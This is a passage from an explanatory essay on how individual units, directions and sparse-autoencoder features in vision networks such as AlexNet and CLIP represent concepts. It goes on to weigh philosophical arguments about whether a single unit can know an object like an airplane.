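Averages can hide misses, so the researchers should also report how often the unit fires in each group at one fixed threshold. With a threshold of 5, the unit in the table would fire at a typical empty runway. With a threshold of 7.5, it would fire at a typical airplane in either setting but not at a typical scene without one. The higher threshold would make the unit a better airplane detector, but the later layers receive the full activation, so the runway could still affect the network's answer.

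The same design can test for wings, although they are part of the airplane. One group of photographs would show airplanes with their wings in view, and another would show airplanes with their wings hidden behind a hangar door. The remaining groups would show winged things that aren't airplanes, such as kites and gulls, and things without wings. Suppose the averages were:

| | Wings visible | No wings visible |
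|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 14 | 3 |
| Not an airplane | 12 | 1 |

The wings add 11 and the rest of the airplane adds 2, so "wing detector" is a much better name for this unit. On Neander's account, its response to a kite would probably be correct, because the kite has the visible feature the unit responds to. Millikan could still count the response to the kite as a mistake if, in training, the unit's responses to wings had helped the later layers only when the wings belonged to an airplane.

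## One unit or a pattern across many

Suppose one unit responds to wings and another to pale metal. The wing unit also responds to gulls, and the metal unit also responds to kettles, so neither detects airplanes by itself, but a picture that activates both probably shows an airplane. A researcher who tested the units one at a time would conclude that the layer has no airplane detector, even though later layers could find airplanes by combining the two.

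### Units as axes, mixtures as directions

A layer with two units turns each picture into two activations, which we can plot as a point on a graph with one axis per unit. A layer with 256 units needs 256 axes, but the arithmetic is the same. A direction is a list of weights, one for each unit, and a picture's activation along that direction is

w · a = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where a₁ to aₙ are the units' activations and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. Here is an invented example with two units and eight pictures:

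| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Cat 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Cat 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Cat 4 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Car 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Car 2 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Car 3 | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Car 4 | 7 | 9 | −2 |

Units A and B each sort only five of the eight pictures correctly, even with the best threshold. Their activations rise and fall together, perhaps because both units respond more to large, sharp subjects, and this shared variation hides the difference between cats and cars. Subtracting one activation from the other removes the shared variation, so the direction with weights 1 and −1 separates all eight pictures correctly.

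A unit in the next layer with those two weights would output 2 for every cat and, after ReLU, 0 for every car. So a direction in one layer can become a single unit in the next. The next layer may not contain such a unit, though, because several of its units could each use part of the pattern.

### Random directions and the rotation test

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned whether individual units deserve special attention. They compared the pictures that most activated each unit with the pictures that had the highest activation along random directions. In a digit-recognition network and in AlexNet, the pictures within each set seemed to share a theme, for both units and random directions. They concluded that there is "no distinction" between individual units and random mixtures of them.

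If that is right, an "airplane unit" is no more special than many unnamed mixtures of units. But the evidence came from the pictures that activated each unit or mixture most strongly, and these are a poor guide to how it responds to other pictures.

In their 2017 study, Bau and colleagues tested the idea with network dissection. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places and multiplied their activations, f(x), by a random rotation matrix Q. Each new axis was then a random mixture of all 256 units. A rotation loses no information. If the rest of the network computes its answer as g(f(x)), it can compute the same answer from the rotated activations r = Qf(x) as

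g(Qᵀr) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

because Qᵀ undoes the rotation. The network's accuracy is therefore exactly the same. If concepts matched most directions equally well, the rotated axes should have matched about as many concepts as the units did. They matched 80% fewer. Smaller rotations produced smaller losses.

In the longer article on dissection, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number of matched concepts fell in both. They also retrained the top layers of an AlexNet from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with rotated ones, so the network could learn the task almost equally well without units that match concepts.

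For most of the illustrated concepts, the best unit also had a higher overlap score than the best rotated axis. The results for heads show why Szegedy and colleagues may have missed the difference. The top pictures for one mixture consistently looked like heads, but across the whole collection the mixture overlapped less with heads than the best unit did.

Units probably differ from other directions because ReLU acts on each unit separately. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such axes a "privileged basis", meaning that the network's design makes them special, which may encourage concepts to line up with them. This alignment also depends on training. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales activations, accuracy rose slightly but far fewer concepts matched units. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to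 rotate during training.

The rotation test is good evidence that units are favoured axes. It doesn't show that each concept has its own unit, because a unit can match a concept better than a random mixture of units does and still match it only partly. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how closely they agree, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. With 256 units, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/16, ignoring the sign, with any given unit. Suppose the best direction for airplanes has a cosine of 1/2 with unit 150. The unit would be far closer to that direction than a random axis would be, and rotation would destroy the match. Yet three quarters of the direction's squared weight would be on the other 255 units.

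### Units with several subjects, subjects with no unit

Some units respond to more than one concept. Olah and colleagues describe an InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such units make a network hard to analyse. If a unit that responds to five concepts feeds another that responds to five, the single weight between them affects 25 pairs of concepts at once.

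CLIP also has polysemantic units, but their subjects are often suspiciously related. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined". One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. The words look similar, but the neurons also respond to other things associated with each subject. The link could date from early in training, before the network could distinguish the words, or it could be a way to save units. Goh and colleagues haven't ruled out coincidence, because with so many possible subjects, some pairs will have similar names by chance.

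Goh and colleagues say that CLIP has no dedicated neuron for the vast majority of people it recognises, and represents them with combinations of neurons. The Trump neuron, for example, helps represent Mike Pence. Its response to Pence would be a false alarm if the neuron were treated as a Trump detector, but it is useful evidence when combined with other neurons' responses.

Whether a subject gets its own unit seems partly a matter of chance. Every CLIP model that Goh and colleagues examined has an Australia neuron, but some have no UK neuron, and in those models the UK seems to share a Europe neuron.

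They also found combinations for emotions by calculating which image neurons would most raise the score for captions such as "I feel jealous". The main contributors for "jealous" were a success neuron and a grumpy neuron, and for "bored" a relaxed neuron and the same grumpy neuron. "Intimate" combined a soft smile and a heart with a negative weight on sickness. The combinations distinguish jealousy from boredom, which the grumpy neuron alone can't do. The team removed some neurons from these lists by hand, so the published combinations are tidier than the network's own.

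A few neurons can still carry a lot of information. Goh and colleagues trained a classifier that used an average of three CLIP neurons per ImageNet class. The right class was among its top five predictions for 56.4% of pictures, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. That is impressive for so few neurons, but the top five still missed the right class for over 40% of pictures.

### How many filters a concept needs

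Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much a single unit leaves out. They used the dissection pictures and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each of 682 concepts with outlines, they found the filter with the best overlap score, then trained a weighted combination of all the filters in the layer to mark the same concept:

M(x; w) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

Aₖ(x) is filter k's response at a position, and Tₖ is the filter's threshold from network dissection. The bracket equals 1 if the response is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The function σ converts the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, and positions above one half count as part of the concept. Both the best filter and the combination were tested on new pictures.

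In the last convolutional layer, the combination of filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of the concepts. Most exceptions had few training pictures or involved very small objects. Results were best with about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In networks trained with labels, combinations typically raised the overlap score to between two and four times that of the best single filter.

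Part of that gain could come from the threshold, which limits how high a single filter's overlap score can be. A combination can cover more of the object by adding together the active regions of several filters. But Fong and Vedaldi also ran a test that avoids this problem, using each filter's average activation to decide whether a picture contained the concept. Combinations did at least as well as single filters for 88.1% of concepts. For most kinds of concept, accuracy levelled off at about 50 filters.

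They also found that the same filter could be the best one for several concepts. One such filter responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, although "animal torso" may describe it better than three separate labels. For about 82% of concepts, filters with higher overlap scores tended to get larger weights in the combination. Good single units contribute to the combination but rarely contain all the information that the layer has about the concept. The test shows where information is available, but it doesn't show whether later layers combine the filters in the same way.

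### Packing more features than there are units

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues proposed it after finding that a car unit in InceptionV1 feeds many polysemantic units in the next layer, including some that seem to be dog detectors.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in tiny networks that compress a list of features, x, into a shorter list, h, and then try to recover it:

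h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In one case, the network had five features and two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and gave them perpendicular directions. When they were rarely active, it represented more than two, with some interference between them.

For example, suppose five features have directions of equal length, spaced 72° apart around a circle in the order cat, teapot, car, tree, boat. If a picture contains only a cat, the recovered value for each feature before ReLU is the cosine of its angle from the cat direction. That gives 1 for the cat, 0.31 for the teapot and boat, and −0.81 for the car and tree. Setting b to −0.31 and applying ReLU reduces every value except the cat's to zero.

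The scheme fails when certain subjects appear together. If the picture contains a cat and a car, each gets 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the teapot gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the same adjustment, only the teapot remains, even though it isn't in the picture. But if each subject appears independently in 1% of pictures, two or more appear together in only about 0.1%, so this error is rare. If each appeared in half the pictures, the figure would be 81%.

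In this arrangement, no unit could belong to a single subject, because the five subjects have five different directions, which can't all lie along two axes. The horizontal axis, for example, has a value of 1 for cats, 0.31 for teapots and boats, and −0.81 for cars and trees.

Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. One prediction of superposition is that concepts should share units less in a layer with more units. When Zhou and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet from 256 to 768 units, many more concepts matched a unit, while accuracy stayed about the same. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units didn't add significantly more matches. The initial gain fits superposition, but a wider layer also gives each concept more chances to match a unit by luck. The gain could have levelled off because the network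 had run out of useful concepts to separate.

In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) looked for superposition in a transformer version of CLIP. They made 500 pictures of simple coloured shapes and recorded how 24,576 units responded. One of the most selective units responded strongly to circles, squares and pink. They consider this proof of superposition, but superposition also requires the layer to represent more features than it has dimensions, which they didn't measure. They also found that pairs of features that shared more units were harder to tell apart in CLIP's output, though they describe the correlation as weak.

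Directions may not be the right thing to look for either. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling up a layer's activations can switch units in later layers on or off, so the same direction can have different effects at different strengths. Labels for single units have a similar problem, as with CLIP's East Africa neuron, whose subject changes with how strongly it activates.

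### What a CLIP neuron adds to the output

More recent work on CLIP labels neurons by what they contribute to the output instead of by the pictures that excite them. Researchers can then compare a neuron's contribution directly with the list that CLIP's text side produces for a word. Gandelsman and colleagues, whose method for avoiding self-repair follows a neuron's influence through later attention heads, calculated the contribution of neuron n for picture I as

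φₙ(I) = Σₕ Σᵢ pᵢ(I) · aᵢₕ(I) · vₙₕ

pᵢ is the neuron's activation on patch i, and aᵢₕ is the weight that attention head h gives that patch. vₙₕ is a list of numbers that depends only on the network's weights, so it is the same for every picture.

Because vₙₕ differs between heads, a neuron's contribution could point in different directions for different pictures. Gandelsman and colleagues found that replacing each contribution with its best approximation along a single direction per neuron barely changed accuracy on ImageNet. In the layer they examined most closely, that direction explained 48.2% of the variation in the contributions, so much of the remaining variation seems to matter little for classification.

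A neuron's single direction can represent more than one subject. The team approximated each neuron's direction by a weighted sum of the directions for words or picture descriptions, and needed 128 descriptions per neuron to get close to the original accuracy. One neuron's list included a stretch limousine, "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the pictures where that neuron contributed most showed both cars and boats.

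They then tested whether these overlaps could cause mistakes. For pairs of classes such as dogs and deer, they found words that the relevant neurons associated with the wrong class, and used an image generator to combine those words with the right object. On average, about 23 of 100 dog pictures made CLIP choose "deer" over "dog", compared with 0.3 when the team chose neurons at random. For the other four pairs, the average was five to eight. The attacks used words from 100 neurons at a time, so they show that shared neurons can cause mistakes but don't measure how much any one neuron contributes.

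Groups of neurons can also locate objects well. For each class name, the team averaged the activation maps of the 200 best-matching neurons and marked the areas with high values as the object. This labelled 78.1% of pixels correctly and gave an overlap score of 59.0%. Single units score far lower in network dissection, but the tests differ, because this method only had to separate one main object from its background.

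### Pairs of neurons and attention heads

Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, divided neurons into smaller parts. They studied a convolutional CLIP model in the same family as the one with the Spider-Man neuron. Its final layer has several attention heads, and they treated each pairing of a neuron with a head as a separate component instead of adding up the neuron's effects through all the heads.

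ImageNet accuracy stayed at 70.7% when each pair's contribution was approximated by one direction. It fell to 66.9% with one direction per whole neuron and was only 70.0% with four.

The one-direction result for pairs, which Bu and Gandelsman present as a finding, follows from the arithmetic. For a given neuron and head, vₙₕ is fixed, so a picture can change the size of the contribution but not the line it lies along. The comparison with neurons is more informative because it shows that a neuron's effects through different heads do not all point the same way. But each neuron belongs to dozens of pairs, so one direction per pair allows many more directions than four per neuron.

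Some neuron-head pairs are more specific than the neuron alone. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies in general, but its pairing with head 21 contributes most for clothing with butterflies on it. Most pairs have little effect on accuracy, which fell by about five points when 20% of them were kept and the rest were fixed at their averages.

The pairs are still polysemantic. Bu and Gandelsman measured how similar the top ten pictures for each component were, and found that far more pairs than neurons had closely related pictures. But they compared raw counts, and there are many more pairs than neurons. The butterfly example shows that a pair can be more specific than its neuron, but it doesn't show that pairs in general have only one subject.

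### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to describe the activations of the first. From a list of activations x, it calculates

z = TopK(ReLU(W_encᵀ(x − b)))

x̂ = W_decᵀz + b

The list z is much longer than x, but TopK keeps only its K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Each entry in z is called a feature, and W_dec gives it a direction in the original layer. Because only a few features can be active at once, researchers hope that each will correspond to one subject, even where the network's own units are polysemantic.

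*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* uses an autoencoder with 131,072 features, at most 256 of them active at once, to study LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures. For each of the first 5,000 features, a larger model proposed labels based on the five pictures and five texts that activated the feature most.

The method labelled 2,291 features as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal, and left about 42% unlabelled. The multimodal count depends on how similar a feature's picture and text labels must be, and ranged from 223 with a lenient cut-off to 23 with a strict one.

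To check the labels, the researchers had CLIP rank all of them by how well they fitted a feature's pictures. The feature's own label came first 45% of the time and in the top five 79% of the time, roughly three times as often as with the previous method. But this check used the same strongly activating pictures that the labels were generated from.

Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP, for example in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. The LLaVA figures don't apply to CLIP's image encoder, because LLaVA also processes written questions and answers.

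### Whether a feature is part of the network

An autoencoder feature that responds only to cats is a single entry in the autoencoder's list of features, not a cat neuron in the original network. The network did not contain that entry before researchers trained the autoencoder, and it gives the same answers without the autoencoder. The feature may still resemble a cat neuron, since it is a single item and could detect cats better than any unit in the network.

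A feature describes a pattern across many units, much as a price index is a weighted combination of many prices. The index can describe a real change in an economy, though it is not the price of any single item. Likewise, the pattern may be real and the network may depend on it, even though no single unit produces it.

What an autoencoder finds also depends partly on how many features researchers give it and how many they allow to be active at once. An autoencoder with fewer features might have a single one for cats, while one with more might have separate features for Siamese cats, tabbies and cat faces, even though the original network is the same.

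An autoencoder can't show whether units are favoured axes either. If researchers rotated a layer's activations, they could rotate the autoencoder's weights to match, and it would describe the activations equally well with the same features. The rotation test depends on the difference between units and other directions, and the autoencoder's training doesn't use that difference.

Changing a feature can provide evidence that the pattern matters. In the LLaVA study, researchers fixed single features at about 20 times the average activation and asked the model for a story about a person. The stories changed, but the study shows only a few examples, and such a high value might put the network in a state that ordinary pictures never produce. The autoencoder was part of the model during this test, so its features were components of the combined system, but the same intervention in the original network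 would mean changing many units at once.

An autoencoder could still support a claim about a particular unit. Suppose one trained on the scene network had a feature that detected airplanes with high precision and recall. Researchers could calculate the share of its direction's squared weight on unit 150:

share = w₁₅₀² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w₅₁₂²)

If the share were 95%, the feature would be almost the same as the unit, and the name "airplane unit" would be reasonable. If it were 5%, the unit would be one contributor among many, even if it had the largest weight of all 512.

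## Whether a unit can know an object

If a unit responds reliably to airplanes and the network depends on it, it may seem natural to say that the unit knows what an airplane is. For unit 150, the airplane unit that Bau and colleagues found in a scene network, the argument would run:

1. The unit responds reliably to airplanes.
2. Its response is about airplanes.
3. The network uses the response as a sign of airplanes.
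4. Whatever meets these three conditions knows airplanes.
5. Therefore, the unit knows airplanes.

The first three premises are open to doubt. Most of the unit's activations on ordinary photographs are probably false alarms, its response may represent pale winged shapes rather than airplanes, and nobody has shown that the network uses it for airplanes in general. But another unit might do better on all three, so we can grant them and test the fourth. If the fourth premise is false, even a perfect detector might not know anything.

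### What "knows airplanes" could mean

A person can know that an airplane is overhead, be able to tell airplanes from other things, or have the concept of an airplane. None of these guarantees the others. Someone told by a friend that an airplane is overhead knows it is there without having picked it out. A toddler may sort pictures of airplanes from pictures of birds with little idea of what an airplane is. A man blind from birth can have the concept but can't find the airplane in a photograph.

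The argument works best if "knows" means only that the unit can tell airplanes from other things. A unit that outputs high numbers for airplanes and low numbers for everything else does this, much as a coin-sorting machine separates coins. But in that sense of "knows", the conclusion adds nothing to the first premise. Knowing that an airplane is present normally requires believing that one is, and having the concept of an airplane usually requires some grasp of how airplanes relate to other things.

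### The airplane unit and the lamp

Suppose researchers keep the layers leading up to unit 150, discard everything after it, and wire the unit to a lamp. The lamp lights when the highest value on the unit's map exceeds 23.4, the threshold Bau and colleagues used. The unit responds to every picture as before, so its selectivity, overlap score, precision and recall are unchanged.

In a second version, the researchers leave the network whole but scramble the weights that the next layer applies to the unit's output. A VGG-16 has about 200,000 of these weights for this unit, because pooling reduces the unit's map to 7 by 7 values and each of the 4,096 units in the next layer has its own weight for each value. Unit 150 still responds to airplanes, but its output might now raise the score for bedrooms instead of airfields. Mallory notes in *Representation in LLMs* that a medium can vary in ways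 that none of the operations using it are sensitive to. Here, the unit's activation still varies with airplanes, but the later layers can no longer use that variation as they did.

If the unit knows airplanes in both versions, then knowledge requires only the right response, and by that standard a smoke alarm knows about smoke. If it knows airplanes in only the first version, the knowledge depends partly on something outside the unit, because the unit itself is the same in both.

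A defender of the argument can accept the second option. With the weights scrambled, the third premise is false, so the argument no longer implies that the unit knows anything. Many things have properties that depend on their surroundings. A key stops opening a door when someone changes the lock, but it was still the key that opened the door before then. Scrambling the weights therefore shows only that the unit couldn't know airplanes by itself, not that it couldn't know them as part of a working network.

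The lamp is a harder case, because a person can take over the network's role. Suppose a guard in a windowless room opens the hangar doors whenever the lamp lights. The unit responds reliably to airplanes, its response is about airplanes if it ever was, and the guard uses it as a sign of airplanes. Yet the guard, not the unit, knows that an airplane is outside. Similarly, a thermometer responds reliably to temperature and its reading can be wrong, but when a nurse uses it to find out whether a patient has a fever, it is the nurse who then knows.

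So the fourth premise fails as it stands, unless we accept that thermometers know things. Someone could try to repair it by requiring that the signal's user be a network rather than a person, but it is hard to see why use by a network would turn a signal into knowledge. To know an object, the unit must meet some further condition, and philosophers disagree about what that condition is.

### Whether the unit has the concept

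The missing condition may be having the concept of an airplane. Otsuka (2026), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, sorts theories of concepts into four approaches, based on abstraction, similarity, function and invariance. A unit could therefore do well by the standard of one approach and badly by that of another.

Freiesleben starts from what people can do with concepts instead of defining them. Someone with a concept can decide fairly competently what it applies to and can perform certain tasks. A child has learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult sums she has never seen before, although she may have learned it only for positive numbers. His two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept follow the same pattern. The part must coactivate with the concept's instances and have the concept's functional role in the model's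 predictions.

He concludes that single units probably fail both conditions. A unit often coactivates only weakly with the concept, and removing one unit reduces accuracy on a class by only about 8% on average. He infers that removing all 37 units that match "airplane" in one ResNet would probably make the network only slightly worse at detecting airplanes.

Nobody has run that test, and the inference is weak because the 37 units may be redundant. Removing 20 units together nearly eliminated the scene network's ability to recognise ski resorts. A similar result for airplanes would show that the group has the functional role, but it wouldn't support the claim about any single unit.

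The unit wired to the lamp meets Freiesleben's conditions better than the unit in the network does. It is as active for airplanes as it was in the network, and removing it leaves the device unable to signal them. A unit could therefore meet both conditions without knowing anything. This is no objection to Freiesleben, who isn't defining knowledge.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that people often confuse two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, a representation is a mechanism with identifiable effects on behaviour. In the relational sense, a model represents something in the world by corresponding to it, and a detailed model does so part by part. In a linear regression, for example, nearly every variable stands for a known quantity, such as height or income. The lattice gas, a model of fluid flow, is at the other extreme. It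 runs in discrete time steps on a two-dimensional grid and reproduces large-scale patterns of flow, but most of its parts have no counterpart in a real fluid.

Duede considers neural networks similar to the lattice gas. Their inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, but he finds no good reason to believe that individual units generally do. In his view, researchers who describe deep layers as combining simple concepts into complex ones have assumed that the layers contain concepts. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) notes that machine learning, neuroscience and the philosophy of science developed their ideas of representation independently, which may help explain the confusion.

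Duede's criticism is fair when the only evidence is that networks have layers. Network dissection tests whether a unit corresponds to airplanes rather than assuming it does, so it could supply the missing reason, though low overlap scores make that reason weak so far. Kieval (2026) is more sceptical than Duede, arguing in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that the usual practice of applying generic networks to scientific problems does not amount to scientific representation. Duede and Kieval both ask what a scientist can learn about the world from a network's parts, but a unit could be useless for that and still be a good detector.

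Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, takes a more favourable view. He treats having a concept as a matter of abilities and doesn't require consciousness or mental states. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the things it applies to, from its meaning, which includes its connections to other concepts (a cat is an animal and usually has fur). We can tell that a network has the extension if it responds to the right things. Räz thinks that networks also learn some of the meaning. For example, a scene network that develops a response to airplanes and uses it to recognise hangars has learned a connection that wasn't in the labels.

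Räz is cautious about the evidence for concepts in individual units, although Freiesleben describes him as finding it compelling. He writes that individual neurons are not the only place where networks represent concepts, and he considers the methods for finding concepts unreliable because they depend on examples. The same photographs could fit a network that responds to airplanes or one that responds to shiny tubes with horizontal bars. He recommends combining methods with different weaknesses, since a shared result is less likely to come from a flaw in any one of them.

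On Räz's account, the unit wired to the lamp has at most the extension of "airplane". The connection between airplanes and hangars lies in the later weights, which the lamp version discards and the other version scrambles. Even the extension may depend on what else the network has learned. Räz compares a network's concepts to a language's colour words. Languages with more colour words divide the range of colours differently, so adding a word can shift the boundaries of the others.

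### Something that does the job of a concept

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) offers a way to credit networks with something less than concepts. A functional concept proxy is a part of a network that plays the same causal role as a concept in some tasks but not in others, much as a colleague can vote for you at a meeting without doing the rest of your job.

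Boge holds that real concepts are fairly stable, open to revision, and able to combine with one another. He borrows an example of a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats a third dog as a threat. The dog seems to combine its representations of particular animals with its representations of roles such as hunting partner or threat. Unit 150's output can't be taken apart and recombined in this way, because it is one number at each position in the picture.

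The unit fits Boge's description of a proxy, at least for classifying scenes, but so do much simpler things. Boge finds deep networks special because they develop proxies by themselves, but he says that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for *person* too, because its makers built one in. The unit wired to the lamp would therefore also have a proxy for *airplane*, which suggests that having a proxy isn't enough for knowledge.

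Boge also argues that networks have only proxies, partly because of the mistakes an image generator made. Some of the generator's units produced greyish-violet smudges in its pictures. If the generator treats these smudges as being as meaningful as beds, he argues, it is doubtful that anything is meaningful to it, and learned correlations between pixels explain its pictures just as well. But someone with a migraine may see zigzag lines across her bedroom and still have the concept of a bed. Similarly, the fact that some units produce meaningless smudges doesn't show what the bed units do.

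Boge's argument about learning is stronger. A biology student may start out knowing only that "epigenetics" sounds like "genetics", then gradually connect it with prions, diabetes and antibiotics. Unit 150 has a fixed set of connections, and its network was trained only to choose the right scene label. Boge allows that crediting networks with concepts may become easier to defend as they take in more kinds of input. The case would be stronger for a network that could connect airplanes with timetables and engine sounds, but most of those connections would lie outside the airplane unit.

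Boge's discussion also suggests a way to test for the loss of a concept. He cites research on people with Alzheimer's disease, who tend to miss the same items whether the task is naming, sorting or defining them. If unit 150 held the concept of an airplane, removing it should cause failures with airplanes across many tasks. The scene network has only one task, so it can't provide this evidence.

### Thermometers, parrots and reasons

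The thermometer has long been a standard example in the theory of knowledge. Sellars discusses it in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), where he asks when the words "This is green" express knowledge. On the "thermometer view", they do if the speaker tends to say them when, and only when, she is looking at something green in standard conditions.

Sellars agrees that this tendency gives the report some authority, because other people can infer from it that something green is there. But he argues that the speaker must also recognise that authority, which requires her to know that such reports, made in good light, are reliable signs of green things. He says that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say.

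This seems to lead to a regress, because a person couldn't learn that her reports are reliable without first observing some green things. Sellars replies that she can make the reports for years before they count as knowledge. Once she understands that they are reliable, she can remember the earlier cases and use them as evidence, even though she didn't know at the time that the things were green.

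In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom gives the examples of a thermostat that turns on the furnace at 60 degrees, a parrot that says "That's red" when it sees something red, and a piece of iron that rusts in some surroundings but not in others. Each has what he calls a "reliable differential responsive disposition", a tendency to respond reliably to a difference in the world. Brandom thinks that people who know things have these dispositions too, but the parrot doesn't grasp what follows from its words. It doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet", or as implying "That's coloured". On this view nobody can have just one concept, because grasping a concept means being able to draw inferences between it and others.

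The unit wired to the lamp is in the same position as the thermostat. In the intact network, the unit's output raises the score for airfields and may lower the score for bedrooms, which looks a little like reasoning from the presence of an airplane that the scene is probably an airfield and not a bedroom. But those steps take place in later layers, and scrambling those layers' weights would remove them without affecting the unit. They are also probably not inferences in Brandom's sense, because someone who draws an inference can treat it as good or bad, while the trained network multiplies by its weights whether or not the step makes sense.

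Sellars and Brandom set a high standard for knowledge. A dog seems to know that there is food in its bowl, although it can't give reasons for thinking so or explain that its nose is reliable. Boge describes a parrot, Alex, who, unlike Brandom's, could answer questions about whether two objects were the same or different in colour or shape, even when he had never seen the objects before. On the account Boge draws on, having a concept of a colour requires a concept of at least one contrasting colour and of two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes. This standard is much easier to meet than one that requires giving reasons, but a single unit can't meet it.

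Fred Dretske's theory of knowledge requires less than Sellars's. According to *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), someone knows that a thing is so if the information that it is so causes her to believe it. She doesn't have to know that her senses are reliable. The dog can therefore know about the food, but the unit still fails two of Dretske's conditions. His strict standard requires a signal to make the fact certain, and the unit sometimes fires when no airplane is present. He also requires a belief, and even a perfect unit would carry information without having one. Dretske did not think that instruments such as voltmeters had beliefs merely because they carried information.

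A looser theory could require high reliability instead of certainty, but the reliable process would still have to produce something. In people and animals, it produces a belief, which guides action together with other beliefs and desires. The dog walks to the bowl because it believes the food is there and wants to eat. Unit 150 has only its output, and anything that resembles acting on that output happens outside the unit.

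The parrot objection has less force against some whole systems. A model that answers questions about pictures may respond that an airplane is built to fly, and change its answer when told that this one is made of cardboard. The model as a whole, unlike any single unit in it, produces the kinds of connection that Brandom asks for, though whether that amounts to understanding is a separate question.

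### Tracking airplanes and fake barns

The word "reliably" in the first premise also needs a closer look, because a response can be right by luck. In 1981, Robert Nozick proposed that knowledge has to track the truth. If we let the unit's firing stand in for a belief, his conditions become:

1. There is an airplane in the picture.
2. The unit fires.
3. If there were no airplane, the unit would not fire.
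4. If there were an airplane but things were slightly different, the unit would still fire.

Researchers can test Nozick's third condition for units by editing photographs. When Zaigrajew and colleagues erased a volcano from a photograph, the activation of the volcano unit fell almost to zero, as the condition requires. Researchers could test the fourth condition by moving the volcano slightly or changing the light.

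The result can depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 5, the invented unit that responded to both airplanes and runways would typically fire at an empty runway. It would therefore keep firing when someone erased the airplane from a runway, and fail the third condition. With a threshold of 7.5, it would typically stop firing and pass. But the unit has no such threshold itself. It outputs a number, and the lamp's wiring, the researcher or the later layers determine which numbers count as a sign of an airplane. So the unit and whatever reads its output track airplanes together.

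Tracking can also give odd results when airplanes are so rare that most of a unit's alarms are false. When such a unit fires at a real airplane, it may well stop firing if someone erases the airplane, and it may keep firing if the airplane moves a little. The unit would then meet Nozick's conditions for knowing about this airplane. But the guard who sees the lamp light up would be right to bet that no airplane is there. An account of knowledge meant to explain why we can rely on someone who knows shouldn't ignore the false alarms.

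Alvin Goldman's 1976 example of the fake barns shows how surroundings affect whether someone knows what they are seeing. Henry is driving through a district where people have put up painted facades that look just like barns from the road, but he doesn't know this. He happens to look at the only real barn and thinks, "That's a barn." He is right, but many philosophers say he doesn't know it, because he would have thought the same about any of the facades.

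A barn unit could be in the same position. If all the training photographs show barns from the road, it may respond to the front wall, and so to every facade. Only one in 21 of its detections would be correct in a district with one real barn and 20 facades, compared with more than 99.9% in a district with 1,000 barns and one facade. The unit and its response to a real barn could be identical in both districts.

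So the unit's reliability depends partly on its surroundings. The lamp might be reliable when the camera is outside a real airfield, but not when the same camera is on a film set full of plywood airplanes. If the first premise means only that the unit was reliable on the training pictures, it doesn't rule out the unit being right by luck in this way. The fourth premise would have to require reliability in the surroundings where the unit is now working.

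This doesn't separate units from people, however, because Henry's eyes and brain are also the same in both districts. One difference may be that Henry can stop the car and walk around the barn, whereas the unit receives whatever the earlier layers pass on. Philosophers also disagree about Henry's case. Ernest Sosa holds that Henry has a basic kind of knowledge, because he reaches a correct belief through his ability to recognise barns. Someone who agrees with Sosa could say the same about a unit's success, if a unit could have beliefs and abilities.

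### Whether a part can know

Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, deny that any part of a thinking creature can know things. Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Hacker, a philosopher, were objecting to colleagues who write that the brain knows, believes or decides. They call this the "mereological fallacy", after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. They argue that a person knows things but her brain does not, just as an airplane flies but its engines do not.

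The examples don't prove the point by themselves, because some descriptions apply to both parts and wholes. Bennett and Hacker acknowledge that a leg can hurt and a head can itch. They argue that knowledge is like flying rather than hurting because it is connected to ability. An animal that knows something can act in ways that it couldn't if it were ignorant, and it shows its knowledge by doing so. A child who thinks the cat is under the sofa can go and look there, and can look puzzled if the cat has gone, but no part of her brain can do either.

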